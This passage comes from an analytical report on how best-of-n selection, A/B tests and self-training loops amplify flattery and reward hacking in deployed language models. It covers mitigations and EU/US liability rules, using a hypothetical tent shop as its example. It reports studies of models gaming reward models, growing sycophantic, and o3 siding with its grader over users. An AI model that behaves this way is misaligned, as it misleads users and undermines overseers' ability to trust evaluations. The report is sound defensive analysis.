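The outcome also depends on how the model behaves at the start of training. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which strategies that are already common get more reinforcement and become even more common. This gives some support to the model view even under write-back, because if a model already has an honest way to score well, training may strengthen it before the model finds a dishonest one.

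### Whether behaviour comes to match the rewards

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, argue that selection can lead agents to take an action as often as the environment rewards it. They imagine many copies of an agent, each choosing between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In each generation the environment rewards one of the two actions. The copies that took it produce a fixed number of new copies, and the rest disappear.

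The argument assumes that the environment rewards each action with a fixed frequency, independently from one generation to the next, and that it rewards the same action for every copy at once. It also assumes there are so many copies that if each has a 20% chance of choosing an action, exactly 20% of them choose it.

Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in 20%. If every copy always chooses the task, they all disappear the first time the environment rewards the rule. If a share f of them choose the task, the population grows in proportion to f in some generations and to 1 − f in the others. Apart from a constant, its long-run growth rate is

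0.8 × log f + 0.2 × log(1 − f),

which is highest when f is 0.8. The fastest-growing population therefore follows the rule exactly as often as the environment rewards it, and any other mixture loses growth equal to the KL divergence between the two.

Matching depends mainly on the assumption that rewards are shared, which doesn't fit the tent shop. Each customer there reacts to their own reply, so some replies that follow the rule succeed and others fail on the same day. Growth is then proportional to 0.8f + 0.2(1 − f), which is highest when every copy always chooses the task. Matching fits events that affect every copy at once, such as OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o. In most selection loops, the action that succeeds more often should take over.

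Brennan and colleagues' own experiments with small neural networks support the same conclusion. Networks they trained with reinforcement learning moved toward always taking the more frequently rewarded action. Only a network that learned to predict the rewards, and kept training on its whole history, came close to matching them. The researchers haven't tested language models, and they acknowledge that their model leaves out agents that manipulate their evaluators or exploit a flawed reward model.

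The results on how long good behaviour lasts are more useful here. Suppose an agent learns by counting past rewards, and the environment has rewarded it 1,000 times for following a rule. It then takes about 1,000 contrary experiences before the agent breaks the rule half the time. But if an evaluator checks one action per contrary experience, it is more likely than not to have seen a violation after 37. If it checks 100 copies at once, the same formula gives 4. An agent can therefore still do well on a test of average behaviour long after its first failures have reached users.

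Forgetting makes the reversal much faster. An agent that moves its estimate 10% of the way toward each new result will abandon a rule after at most seven contrary experiences, no matter how long it has followed the rule. Among the reward-predicting networks, one that kept training on its full history broke the rule 12% of the time after 21 contrary experiences per situation. Those trained only on the newest experience broke it almost every time after three or four. A company that retrains its model only on last month's winners is closer to the second group. But keeping old examples slows drift in both directions, so it also preserves bad habits from earlier training.

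### Where drift slowed or did not appear

An outside reviewer can slow drift during training. In *ANCHOR*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) attached a supervising language model to AZR and R-Zero, two existing systems in which models invent their own coding or mathematics problems and train on the results. The supervisor criticised the problems, reasoning, answers and results without providing solutions, and a summary of its criticism went into the prompt for the next step. The table gives two measures before self-training, after self-training alone, and after self-training with the supervisor. Lower is better for the first measure, and higher is better for the second.

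| Starting model | Success rate of harmful requests | Resistance to reward hacking from memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 15.6% → 24.1% → 22.5% | 53.7% → 58.5% → 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.9% → 19.7% → 19.1% | 56.1% → 36.6% → 46.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 18.2% → 21.1% → 16.2% | 58.5% → 53.7% → 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 13.7% → 15.6% → 13.9% | 73.2% → 65.9% → 70.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 20.1% → 16.0% → 10.0% | 56.1% → 29.3% → 53.7% |
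| Qwen3 8B | 19.2% → 12.8% → 7.9% | 61.0% → 34.1% → 73.2% |

Without the supervisor, harmful requests succeeded more often in three models and less often in the other three. Two of the three that improved on this measure were base models, which hadn't been through alignment training and so had little alignment to lose. Resistance to reward hacking fell in five of the six models. The supervisor improved nearly every figure, but the 3-billion-parameter model still ended up much less safe than it began. The resistance figures are all consistent with a test of only 41 cases, so a five-point difference would be about two cases.

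Giving the models a fixed set of safety rules produced part of the benefit. Those rules alone raised the largest Qwen3 model's resistance from 34.1% to 43.9%, and with the supervisor it reached 73.2%. Shi and colleagues found that reviewing 30–40% of the material produced most of the gain, so constant supervision may not be necessary.

Requiring an agent to keep its earlier behaviour can also help. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had an optimiser rewrite the steps of customer-service agents to handle complex requests, after which the agents completed 41.8% of simple requests. When the optimiser also had to preserve key features of the original design, the agents completed 52.8% of them and did better on the complex requests too. The study measured ability, not honesty, but a deployer could try the same constraint on honest behaviour.

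Repeated training doesn't always produce the trait that researchers expect. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in a reinforcement-learning run sided more with their grader when its wishes conflicted with those of users or developers. In the LessWrong post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) reports trying to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model, and finding no such effect. Yet *Don't Blame The Preferences* had found that Olmo 3 became more sycophantic during the same kind of training, in which a program checks the answers. A company that tested only for reward-seeking would have missed that change.

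## Safeguards inside the selection loop

A deployer can weaken a selection loop, mark down outputs that the loop's scorer may misjudge, remove bad candidates before selection, or overrule the selection afterwards. All of these safeguards leave gaps, so the deployer also needs to test the whole system's final output.

### Limiting the pressure

The simplest safeguard is to generate fewer drafts. If 5% of the tent shop's drafts flatter the customer and its scorer always ranks those highest, going from 16 drafts to 4 cuts the share of delivered drafts that flatter from 56% to 19%. This also saves money and may reduce quality only slightly, since the first few drafts often bring most of the benefit.

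*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how extra candidates affect a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. In 60 simulated tasks, software sampled up to 75 short candidate movement sequences and used a deliberately inaccurate simulator to score each one for progress and safety. Going from 1 candidate to 75 reduced the share of runs with a safety violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an accurate simulator, the share fell to 4.5%.

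A flawed scorer still helped slightly on average, but adding candidates sometimes made results worse. In one group of tasks involving simulated people, raising the number of candidates from 30 to 75 increased the violation rate from 10% to 18%. The researchers picked out this group after seeing the results, so it is unclear how common such reversals are.

Soft best-of-n keeps all the drafts but selects among them less strongly. Each draft's chance of being chosen is proportional to e^(λs), where s is its score, so a larger λ means stronger selection. In *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), which introduced the method, a smaller λ means stronger selection instead.

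If flattering drafts score one point higher than honest ones and λ is 1, each flattering draft is about 2.7 times as likely to win as an honest one. The share of delivered drafts that are flattering can't exceed 12.5%, however many drafts the shop draws, whereas under strict best-of-n it approaches 100% as the number of drafts grows. The shop also loses some of the benefit of selection, because useful drafts get a smaller advantage too.

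This protection fails if the scorer makes very large errors. With λ at 1, a draft it overrates by ten points is about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen as an equally good draft that it scores correctly. Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that reward models usually learn which of two answers people prefer but not by how much, so errors in the size of a score can grow without limit even when the model fits its training data perfectly. A deployer can limit the damage by replacing each score with its percentile among ordinary drafts, as Khalaf and colleagues do.

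In the robot experiment, soft best-of-n did modestly better than always taking the top score. With the best setting for each kind of simulator error, violations fell by 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points. However, Khattar and colleagues tried four settings and reported the best ones on the same runs, which probably exaggerates the benefit.

Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which varies the number of drafts. For each request, the software draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and delivers the best of that many drafts. This very closely approximates the ideal exponential weighting described earlier. It also gives the deployer finer control, because the average can be a fraction such as 1.5 drafts, while ordinary best-of-n requires a whole number. But it is hardly safer at the same average. With an average of 16 drafts, the shop would deliver flattery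 55% of the time, compared with 56% under ordinary best-of-n.

HedgeTune, from the same paper, chooses the setting for any of these methods. The deployer collects ordinary drafts that have both a score and a measure of true value, and converts the scores to percentiles. HedgeTune then looks for the setting at which slightly stronger selection would neither raise nor lower average true value. For soft best-of-n, this is where the covariance between score and true value among the selected drafts is zero.

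Khalaf and colleagues tested well-chosen settings on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each, using an established reward model to measure true reward and much smaller ones as scorers. When true reward rose and then fell as selection strengthened, soft best-of-n with the right λ reached the peak and avoided the decline. When a scorer's ratings always conflicted with true reward, the best setting was no selection.

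The tent shop has no measures of true value, so it would have to pay people to rate some drafts before launch. A random sample would be inefficient because, with 16 drafts, the winner comes from the top tenth of scores 81% of the time, but only about 30 of 300 randomly chosen drafts would fall in that tenth. The shop should rate a larger share of the high-scoring drafts and correct for the oversampling in the calculation. HedgeTune also assumes that true value changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger, and it could settle on the wrong turning point if that is false.

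Tuning for average true value can switch off a safety measure. Khattar and colleagues refitted their scorer's weights on safety and progress. For one kind of simulator error, the best-fitting weight on safety was zero, and violations rose from 8.5% to 9.2%. That rise could be chance, but a deployer that tuned a chatbot this way might discard a noisy check on harm without noticing.

In A/B tests and prompt optimisation, developers can limit selection pressure by trying fewer candidates or keeping them more alike. Meta's cap on win rates for its AI characters has a similar purpose.

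### Distrusting unfamiliar outputs

Reward models are least reliable on answers unlike those in their training data, and strong selection tends to find such answers. Huang and colleagues designed a pessimistic algorithm that limits how much any answer can gain from a high score. It multiplies the probability of an answer with score s by

max(0, (s − t)/β),

where β sets the degree of pessimism and t is a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The software draws drafts one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to this multiplier.

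Suppose the 5% of drafts that flatter score 1, the rest score 0.5, and β is 0.1. The threshold is then 0.425. Flattering drafts become 5.75 times as likely to be selected and honest ones 0.75 times as likely, so flattery rises from 5% to 29% of selected drafts. Extra drafts don't raise it further, because the limit depends on β, not n.

Huang and colleagues compared this pessimistic algorithm with picking the best of 8,192 answers to school mathematics problems. With the smallest reward model, best-of-n reduced accuracy by 5.6%, while the pessimistic algorithm raised it by 0.9%. With the two largest reward models, the methods did about equally well. The comparison favours the pessimistic algorithm because the researchers tuned β but not n.

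In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) consider that algorithm too conservative because it holds back good unusual answers along with bad ones. Their method, "caution", subtracts an estimate of each answer's unfamiliarity from its score. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers, and use the network's error as the estimate because it is larger for unusual answers. This takes about as much extra computation as running the reward model again.

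The table shows how often the selected answer was correct when a 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 512 drafts per problem. The researchers trained the network only on answers to school mathematics problems.

| Problems | Reward model alone | Unfamiliarity penalty alone | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| Harder mathematics | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
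| Varied difficult reasoning | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

On the two harder sets, the reward model was so misleading that ignoring it worked best. Yu and colleagues report that accuracy on school mathematics peaked at 82.6% and then fell to 81.1% as the number of drafts increased, although they describe it as rising steadily. Some of the gain may come from enforcing the required answer format. In one of their examples, the answer the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and badly formatted, and adding caution moved it down to 996th.

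Yu and colleagues expect similar results on safety tasks, but they tested only reasoning problems. Caution probably wouldn't reduce the tent shop's flattery much. If 5% of ordinary drafts are flattering, the network has trained on many such replies, so they won't look unfamiliar. Honest replies that the model seldom writes, such as an admission that it doesn't know, could get a larger penalty. Neither method helps when the scorer predicts sales correctly but sales are the wrong goal.

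### Filtering before selecting

A filter removes unacceptable drafts before the scorer ranks the rest. Suppose the shop's filter catches 80% of flattering drafts and never removes an honest one. If 5 out of 100 drafts are flattering, 1 of them gets through along with the 95 honest ones, so about 1% of the drafts that pass are flattering. But if the scorer always ranks flattering drafts above honest ones, the top-ranked of 16 drafts that passed will be flattering about 15% of the time.

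| Drafts compared | No filter | Filter catches 80% | Filter catches 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 19% | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| 16 | 56% | 15% | 4.1% |
| 64 | 96% | 49% | 15% |
| 256 | Nearly 100% | 93% | 49% |

The 80% filter protects customers about as well as cutting the number of drafts from 16 to 3, and the shop keeps more of the benefit of choosing among honest drafts. The filter would have to catch about 94% of flattering drafts to bring delivered flattery back down to the model's original 5%.

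Customers receive only the flattery that the filter missed, so the shop would find none if it checked delivered replies with the same filter. An independent check of random drafts that had passed the filter would find flattery in 1% of them, and only an independent check of the delivered replies would find the 15%. If the shop then retrained its model to match the delivered replies (write-back), 15% of new drafts would contain flattery that the filter misses, and best-of-16 sampling would deliver it 93% of the time.

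The robot experiment shows that selection can favor unsafe actions that a filter misses. Khattar and colleagues removed every action that the faulty simulator predicted to be unsafe, then chose the remaining one with the most progress. Unsafe choices rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Part of the rise may have another cause, because the researchers excluded 268 decisions with 5 candidates in which the filter rejected every option. However, missed violations also roughly tripled under the two other kinds of simulator error, where the number of decisions counted hardly changed.

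Those 268 decisions also show that a filter needs a fallback. A shop could send a fixed reply that a person has approved. If it instead generates more drafts until one passes, the filter has more chances to miss a bad one.

### Constraining the decision

A guardrail metric is one that a version must not worsen if it is to win. Such a metric can stop a large deterioration, and Slingshot AI used one to catch a sycophantic prompt for its chatbot Ash.

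Smaller increases are harder to catch. Suppose the shop reviews 1,000 replies from each version, and the new version raises overselling from 5% to 6%. If the shop blocks only statistically significant increases, it will approve this version about three times in four. It could instead require evidence that overselling hasn't risen by more than a set margin, but that would require reviewing more replies. The shop should also compare every release with the same fixed version, because if each release is allowed to be half a percentage point worse than the last, overselling can rise by five points over ten releases.

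A guardrail metric can become a target even if nobody intends to optimise it. When a version fails the check, the team revises it and tries again, so the team ends up keeping versions partly because they score well on the check. Suppose a more flattering version has a 20% chance of passing, perhaps because the sycophancy classifier misses its style. If the team tries ten such versions independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one will pass, and an automatic optimiser can make hundreds of attempts.

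One remedy is to keep another measure, such as a separate human review, out of the loop, so that no one trains on it or uses it to revise versions. The deployer can consult it only occasionally, because each decision based on it starts to make it a target too.

A long-running holdout group can reveal changes too small to see in any single test. The deployer keeps perhaps 1% of users on a fixed version for months and compares them with everyone else. If 5% of replies oversell at the start and each of ten releases adds half a percentage point, the rate rises to 10%. A review of 1,000 replies per version will usually miss each increase but almost always detect the total. Longer comparisons also show effects that take time to develop, such as the retention gain at Chai.

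Holdouts have drawbacks, since the users in them miss real improvements and the provider may retire the old model. Their results can also be misleading if users leave, because a version that drives away the users it harms will look good among those who remain. The deployer therefore needs to track everyone it originally assigned, including those who leave.

Averages can also hide harm to vulnerable people. Suppose a new version flatters users in distress in 25% of replies, up from 5%, and treats everyone else as before. If users in distress receive 2% of all replies, overall flattery rises only from 5% to 5.4%, and a deployer would need to review about 48,000 replies per version to detect the increase reliably. Reviewing 100 replies per version from the affected group would usually be enough. But finding those users means inferring sensitive facts about them, which a company could also use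 to exploit them. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. Twenty independent checks at the usual 5% significance level have a 64% chance of producing at least one.

Another option is to use several reward models and send a reply to a human reviewer when the models disagree. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why this can fail. If all the reward models overrate flattering replies by two points, their scores are the same as if those replies really were two points better. No calculation from the scores alone can distinguish the two cases, so the deployer needs outside evidence, such as human checks.

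Reward models with partly shared errors are also worth fewer than their number suggests. If J of them have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models were worth about 1.5. At that level of correlation, even a thousand would be worth only 1.8. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the researchers measured errors against another reward model, and its own mistakes look like errors that the four share.

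Averaging the scores of several reward models still helps a little. When Afrin and Shihab used reward models to choose among 32 answers to school mathematics problems, averaging five models' scores led to a correct choice 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single model. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did no better. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles work better when their members are different from pretraining onwards, not just in fine-tuning. Some reward hacking remained even then, because all the members made similar errors.

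Meta used a reward model that scored single replies to guide reinforcement learning for its AI characters, and a second reward model that compared replies in pairs to help evaluate the result. But Nie and colleagues trained both reward models from the same Llama model on the same preference data, so they probably share many biases.

People can also veto a winning version, as OpenAI promised to do on behavioural grounds after its flattering GPT-4o update. Quickly reading a few random outputs can miss rare failures. If a version gives a dangerous reply 1% of the time, someone who reads 50 replies has a 61% chance of seeing no dangerous ones. Reviewers would probably find more problems by reading the replies whose scores rose most over the old version's replies to the same prompts. OpenAI's testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update and the company launched it anyway, so reviewers also need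 clear authority to block a release. A human veto works well for prompts and mass emails, but nobody can review every chat reply.

### Testing the assembled system

A scorer can look accurate in tests and still choose badly. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Across all answers, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference ratings. But much of that correlation came from prompts where all the answers were good or all were bad, which doesn't help in choosing among them. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. Selecting the answer GPT-5 scored highest gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given.

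GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of the pairs of answers tied. When Landesberg asked it to compare two answers directly, it achieved 61% of the possible improvement in choosing between them, up from 21% when it scored them separately. Some of those pairs were deliberately easy, though.

A deployer therefore needs to compare selected outputs with unselected ones. For each of several hundred realistic prompts, it can run the loop and keep two drafts, the winner and one chosen at random from all the drafts before filtering. People who don't know which draft won then rate both. The model, prompt and question are the same, so a consistent difference must come from the filter and the scorer. With 500 prompts, this test would usually detect an increase in flattery from 5% to 10% of drafts.

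A minimal test would record:

- the versions of the model, prompt, filter and scorer, and the number of drafts
- every draft, its score and whether the filter removed it
- which draft won and which one the deployer picked at random
- the raters' judgements of both drafts for honesty, usefulness and harm, with separate results for vulnerable users
- how much higher the winner scored on the metric

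Keeping every draft lets the deployer work out later what a smaller n would have delivered, and have people rate those replies as well.

Five hundred prompts are too few to reveal very rare failures, but the shop can test for them by planting examples. It could write a reply that recommends running a stove inside a closed tent, put it among 15 ordinary drafts, and measure how often the scorer picks it. If the scorer picks it 80% of the time, selection makes such replies about 13 times as common (16 × 0.8), however rarely the model writes them. The planted replies should resemble the model's own writing, since the scorer may score a clumsy imitation differently.

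For a chatbot, the test should cover whole conversations, because the effects of selection can multiply from one reply to the next. For A/B tests and prompt optimisers, the unselected baseline is the version in use before the loop began. The deployer should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the scorer or the number of drafts.

The shop can also run the comparison on real customers by giving a random 1% of them unselected replies. This gives up about 1% of the extra sales from selection. The comparison shows whether customers who get selected replies return more tents.

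## Responsibility of model providers, deployers and regulators

Safeguards help only if someone has the ability and a reason to use them. The tent shop knows its metric and which draft won. The model's provider usually sees only requests for text, and the customer sees only one reply.

### What each party can see

The model can't fill these gaps in knowledge. OpenAI (2025) explained in an earlier edition of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, that a model reached through its programming interface (API) can't know whether a separate user exists, or how its messages relate to what that user sees. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a model also rarely knows how people will use its answer or what safeguards are in place. Sixteen requests for the same reply could come from a shop looking for the version that sells best or a researcher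 measuring how much replies vary.

A provider could learn more than the model can, at least from chats. When a customer asks a follow-up question, the shop's software normally sends the model the conversation so far, including the reply the customer received. The provider could match that reply to one of the sixteen drafts it had just generated. If 5% of drafts flatter but 56% of delivered replies do, a sample of 50 conversations would contain about 28 flattering replies, compared with two or three if drafts were chosen at random.

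This method doesn't work for one-off emails, for deployers whose contracts stop the provider from keeping logs, or for deployers that run an open model on their own computers. Prompt optimisation is easier for a provider to notice because every request includes the new prompt. In an A/B test of two prompts, the provider sees both prompts but not the retention figures used to choose between them.

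The Georgetown Law brief on the GPT-4o update, written by former US government technologists, lists unanswered questions, such as who authorised the release, what thresholds it had to meet, and how OpenAI told users about the replies they had received. The answers would be in OpenAI's records, so regulators and researchers have to ask for them.

### Where the main duty should fall

The case for holding the deployer responsible is that it chose the metric, profits from the loop and can switch it off. Legal scholars who follow Guido Calabresi, a pioneer of the economic analysis of law, often argue that liability should fall on whoever can avoid a harm most cheaply. For a selection loop, that is usually the deployer, which can immediately start delivering a random draft instead of one chosen by the metric, without retraining the model.

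The best objection is that small deployers can't test their loops properly, which is true for rare and severe failures but less so for common ones. Comparing a selected and an unselected draft for each of 500 prompts means reading 1,000 drafts, which takes about 33 hours at two minutes each. A company that can afford to train its own scorer can probably pay for that time. A shop that bought its scorer from a vendor may not know what the scorer rewards, so the vendor should have to supply test results. If the shop can't get them, it can still operate without the scorer.

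Holding the provider responsible also makes sense, because one improvement to a model protects the customers of every company that uses it. Suppose a shop draws sixteen drafts for each reply and its scorer always prefers misleading ones. If the provider reduced misleading drafts from 5% to 1%, the share of delivered replies that mislead would fall from 56% to 15%. But the provider would have to reduce misleading drafts to about 0.3% to bring that share back to 5%, and the shop could undo that by drawing more drafts.

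Providers can't monitor every metric that deployers use. They would need sales figures, retention data and private conversations from thousands of businesses, and collecting these would create other problems. They could much more easily publish how often each model's ordinary drafts are flattering or misleading, and how those rates change when common reward models are used to select one of 4, 16 or 64 drafts. Deployers would then know how much risk they were taking on before they built anything.

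Sharing the duty between the two companies makes the most sense, because the harm depends both on how often the model writes bad drafts and on how strongly the scorer favours them. But each company may blame the other, and neither may answer to the customer, who can't tell which of them caused the problem. Joint and several liability, a long-established legal rule, addresses this by letting an injured person claim the full amount from either company and leaving the two to divide the cost.

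The strongest arrangement seems to be separate duties with shared liability for serious harm. The provider would be responsible for the model's ordinary behaviour and for describing it accurately. The deployer would be responsible for any change its deployment loop causes. The tent shop would therefore bear most of the responsibility for its replies.

The division of responsibility disappears when one company is both provider and deployer. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI accepted that it was ultimately responsible for interpreting users' feedback correctly. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe another withdrawal six weeks later, of a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, that was meant to improve the length of responses. OpenAI withdrew it within a week of release because automated monitoring detected an increase in flagged content.

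A provider has less control over what others do with its models. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but made no change for API customers at the time, so other companies could still build loops around it.

### Usage policies and model specifications

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish usage policies that forbid using their models for fraud and similar deception. Such a policy clearly covers a shop that tells its model to lie. A shop that tells its model to be honest, then sends customers the least honest of sixteen drafts, deceives them just as much. But its prompt would look fine to a provider checking for violations, so the policy is hard to enforce.

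OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar blind spot. It ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's firmest rules first, followed by instructions from OpenAI's system messages, from developers (who are deployers when they build products for others), and from users. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

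The five values in the new edition of OpenAI's Model Spec are faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Several of them count against flattery. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails where people most need its abilities. The model should also consider what users would think after learning relevant facts or having time to reflect. It shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. OpenAI concedes that its models don't yet fully follow the spec.

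Most of the rules are defaults that developers and users can change. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. This was meant to keep any change visible and prevent these standards from drifting unnoticed. Selection produces that kind of drift, because the shop can make its replies less truthful without writing any instruction.

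OpenAI also gave four reasons why its models fall short of the Spec. Training can lag behind new rules, teach the wrong behaviour by accident, miss unusual situations, or generalise in unintended ways. All four concern training, but even if a model followed the Spec in every test, a deployment loop could still select its rare violations and pass them to users. OpenAI acknowledges this limit in general terms by describing the Spec as covering the model and not the whole product.

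Some of OpenAI's commitments apply to the company itself, so they could cover deployment loops. OpenAI has stated that it intends to optimise responses for the benefit of users, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This promise is useful, but OpenAI decides which time is beneficial, and it can't determine that from time-on-site alone. The company also promises never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity, but this doesn't cover choosing the version of ChatGPT with the best retention, because that doesn't involve a system message.

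The rule against pursuing revenue applies only to revenue for OpenAI or another model provider. In 2025, OpenAI gave the example of a user on the free plan who is short of money and asks about upgrading. The model should explain that the free plan may be enough, and not push the paid one. A deployer such as a tent shop may still instruct the model to promote its tents.

OpenAI gives developers "broad latitude", partly because it trusts that those who restrict users too much will lose business to competitors. Competition may discourage restrictions that users notice, but it is a poor check on selection among drafts, because customers can't see the drafts they didn't get, and a shop that oversells may gain business from one that doesn't.

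Two firmer rules limit what developers can do. First, OpenAI has committed not to allow its models to be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. This commitment applies to all deployments, and Mowshowitz found these "red lines" unchanged in the October 2026 edition. OpenAI could invoke it against a manipulative loop if it found one. The second rule, which OpenAI added in October 2025, discourages replies that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the model. It has the highest level of authority, so a companion app can't switch it off with a prompt. A scorer trained on retention could still select the drafts that follow it least well.

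Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, puts more emphasis on the model's character. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friend adds real value to their lives, not out of compulsion. The constitution lets operators, Anthropic's term for businesses that build on Claude, restrict and adjust what Claude does, but not turn it against users, for example by having it create false urgency or exploit users' emotions.

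That principle fits the tent shop better than OpenAI's defaults do, because no instruction from the shop can override it. It also describes the harm well, since a loop that favours misleading drafts turns the model against its users. But Anthropic trains Claude to apply the principle to instructions it receives, and the shop never gives one. For the principle to cover loops, Anthropic would have to write it into its contracts with operators and check whether they comply.

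### Manipulation under European law

The EU's AI Act defines the roles differently. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A shop that builds its own assistant on a rented model is therefore probably both the provider and the deployer of the assistant. The AI company is the provider of the model.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies when subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or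 economic situation. Both bans apply to companies that use a system as well as those that sell it.

A selection loop can fall under Article 5 of the EU AI Act even if nobody intended harm, because the ban covers techniques with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. The ban refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, so it is arguable whether it covers one that a scorer found by itself. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines weaken that objection by accepting that a system can learn to manipulate without anyone intending it, for example because its training rewarded manipulation.

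The requirement of significant harm excludes much of the harm that deployment loops are likely to cause. A customer who buys the wrong tent loses some money and perhaps a night's sleep. An airline assistant exploits a passenger's economic situation if it uses their money worries to get them to accept a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund, but a $270 loss may not count as significant harm. Advice to run a stove inside a closed tent would be harmful enough, but it would also have to involve manipulation or deception, not just a mistake.

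Older consumer law suits the ordinary cases better. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans traders from misleading consumers into purchases they wouldn't otherwise have made. The ban applies whether an employee, a model or a scorer produced the claim, even if the harm is small. A Canadian tribunal took the same approach in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot had given a grieving customer the wrong rules for a discounted fare. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

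Article 26 of the Act sets duties for deployers of systems classed as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit. These deployers must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, report serious incidents and keep logs for at least six months. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, which were due to start in August 2026. The rules wouldn't apply to the tent shop either way, because advice about camping equipment isn't high-risk.

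Makers of general-purpose models have their own duties, including giving companies that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. A code of practice from July 2025, which OpenAI signed, lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. Georgetown Law notes that OpenAI had removed mass manipulation from its pre-release risk framework in April 2025, ten days before it finished rolling out the GPT-4o update that flattered users.

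### Whether selection modifies a model

Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that changes someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the change takes more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Selection uses no training compute, so it doesn't count as modifying the model, even if the loop raises misleading replies from 5% to 56%. Training the model on the shop's best-selling replies would almost certainly fall below the limit too.

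Selection can still modify a system. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies one or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original provider didn't foresee it in its assessment and it changes the system's intended purpose or affects its compliance with the Act.

Suppose a recruitment agency buys a tool that writes assessments of job applicants. The agency then adds a scorer that picks, from sixteen assessments of each applicant, the one hiring managers are most likely to accept. Managers may prefer assessments that confirm their first impressions, which would make the tool less accurate without changing its weights. If the seller hadn't planned for such a scorer, the agency would probably take on a provider's duties. This seems right, because the seller tested the tool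 without the scorer.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive raises a similar question about injuries. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can become liable as its manufacturer. Where no product-safety rule defines a substantial modification, the test includes whether an unforeseen change raised the level of risk, which a selection loop could do.

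The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data. It doesn't cover the money a customer loses by buying the wrong tent. If the assistant's advice led to carbon monoxide poisoning, the customer could try to claim from the shop, and perhaps from the AI company as the maker of a defective component. When both are liable, the customer can recover the full amount from either. The companies might argue that the advice was information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. A court would have to decide whether the defect was in the advice itself or in the software that produced it.

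A court can also order a company to disclose relevant evidence once a claim looks plausible, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. This helps customers who saw only one reply, because the shop may have kept the other fifteen. But a company can't disclose what it never recorded, so liability could discourage deployers from keeping drafts or measuring sycophancy. A duty to keep such records would remove that incentive, but the AI Act doesn't impose one for systems that aren't high-risk.

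### Engagement under American law

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs. Operators must make clear that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a protocol for conversations about suicide. When they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law exempts chatbots used only for customer service, so it doesn't cover the tent shop's assistant.

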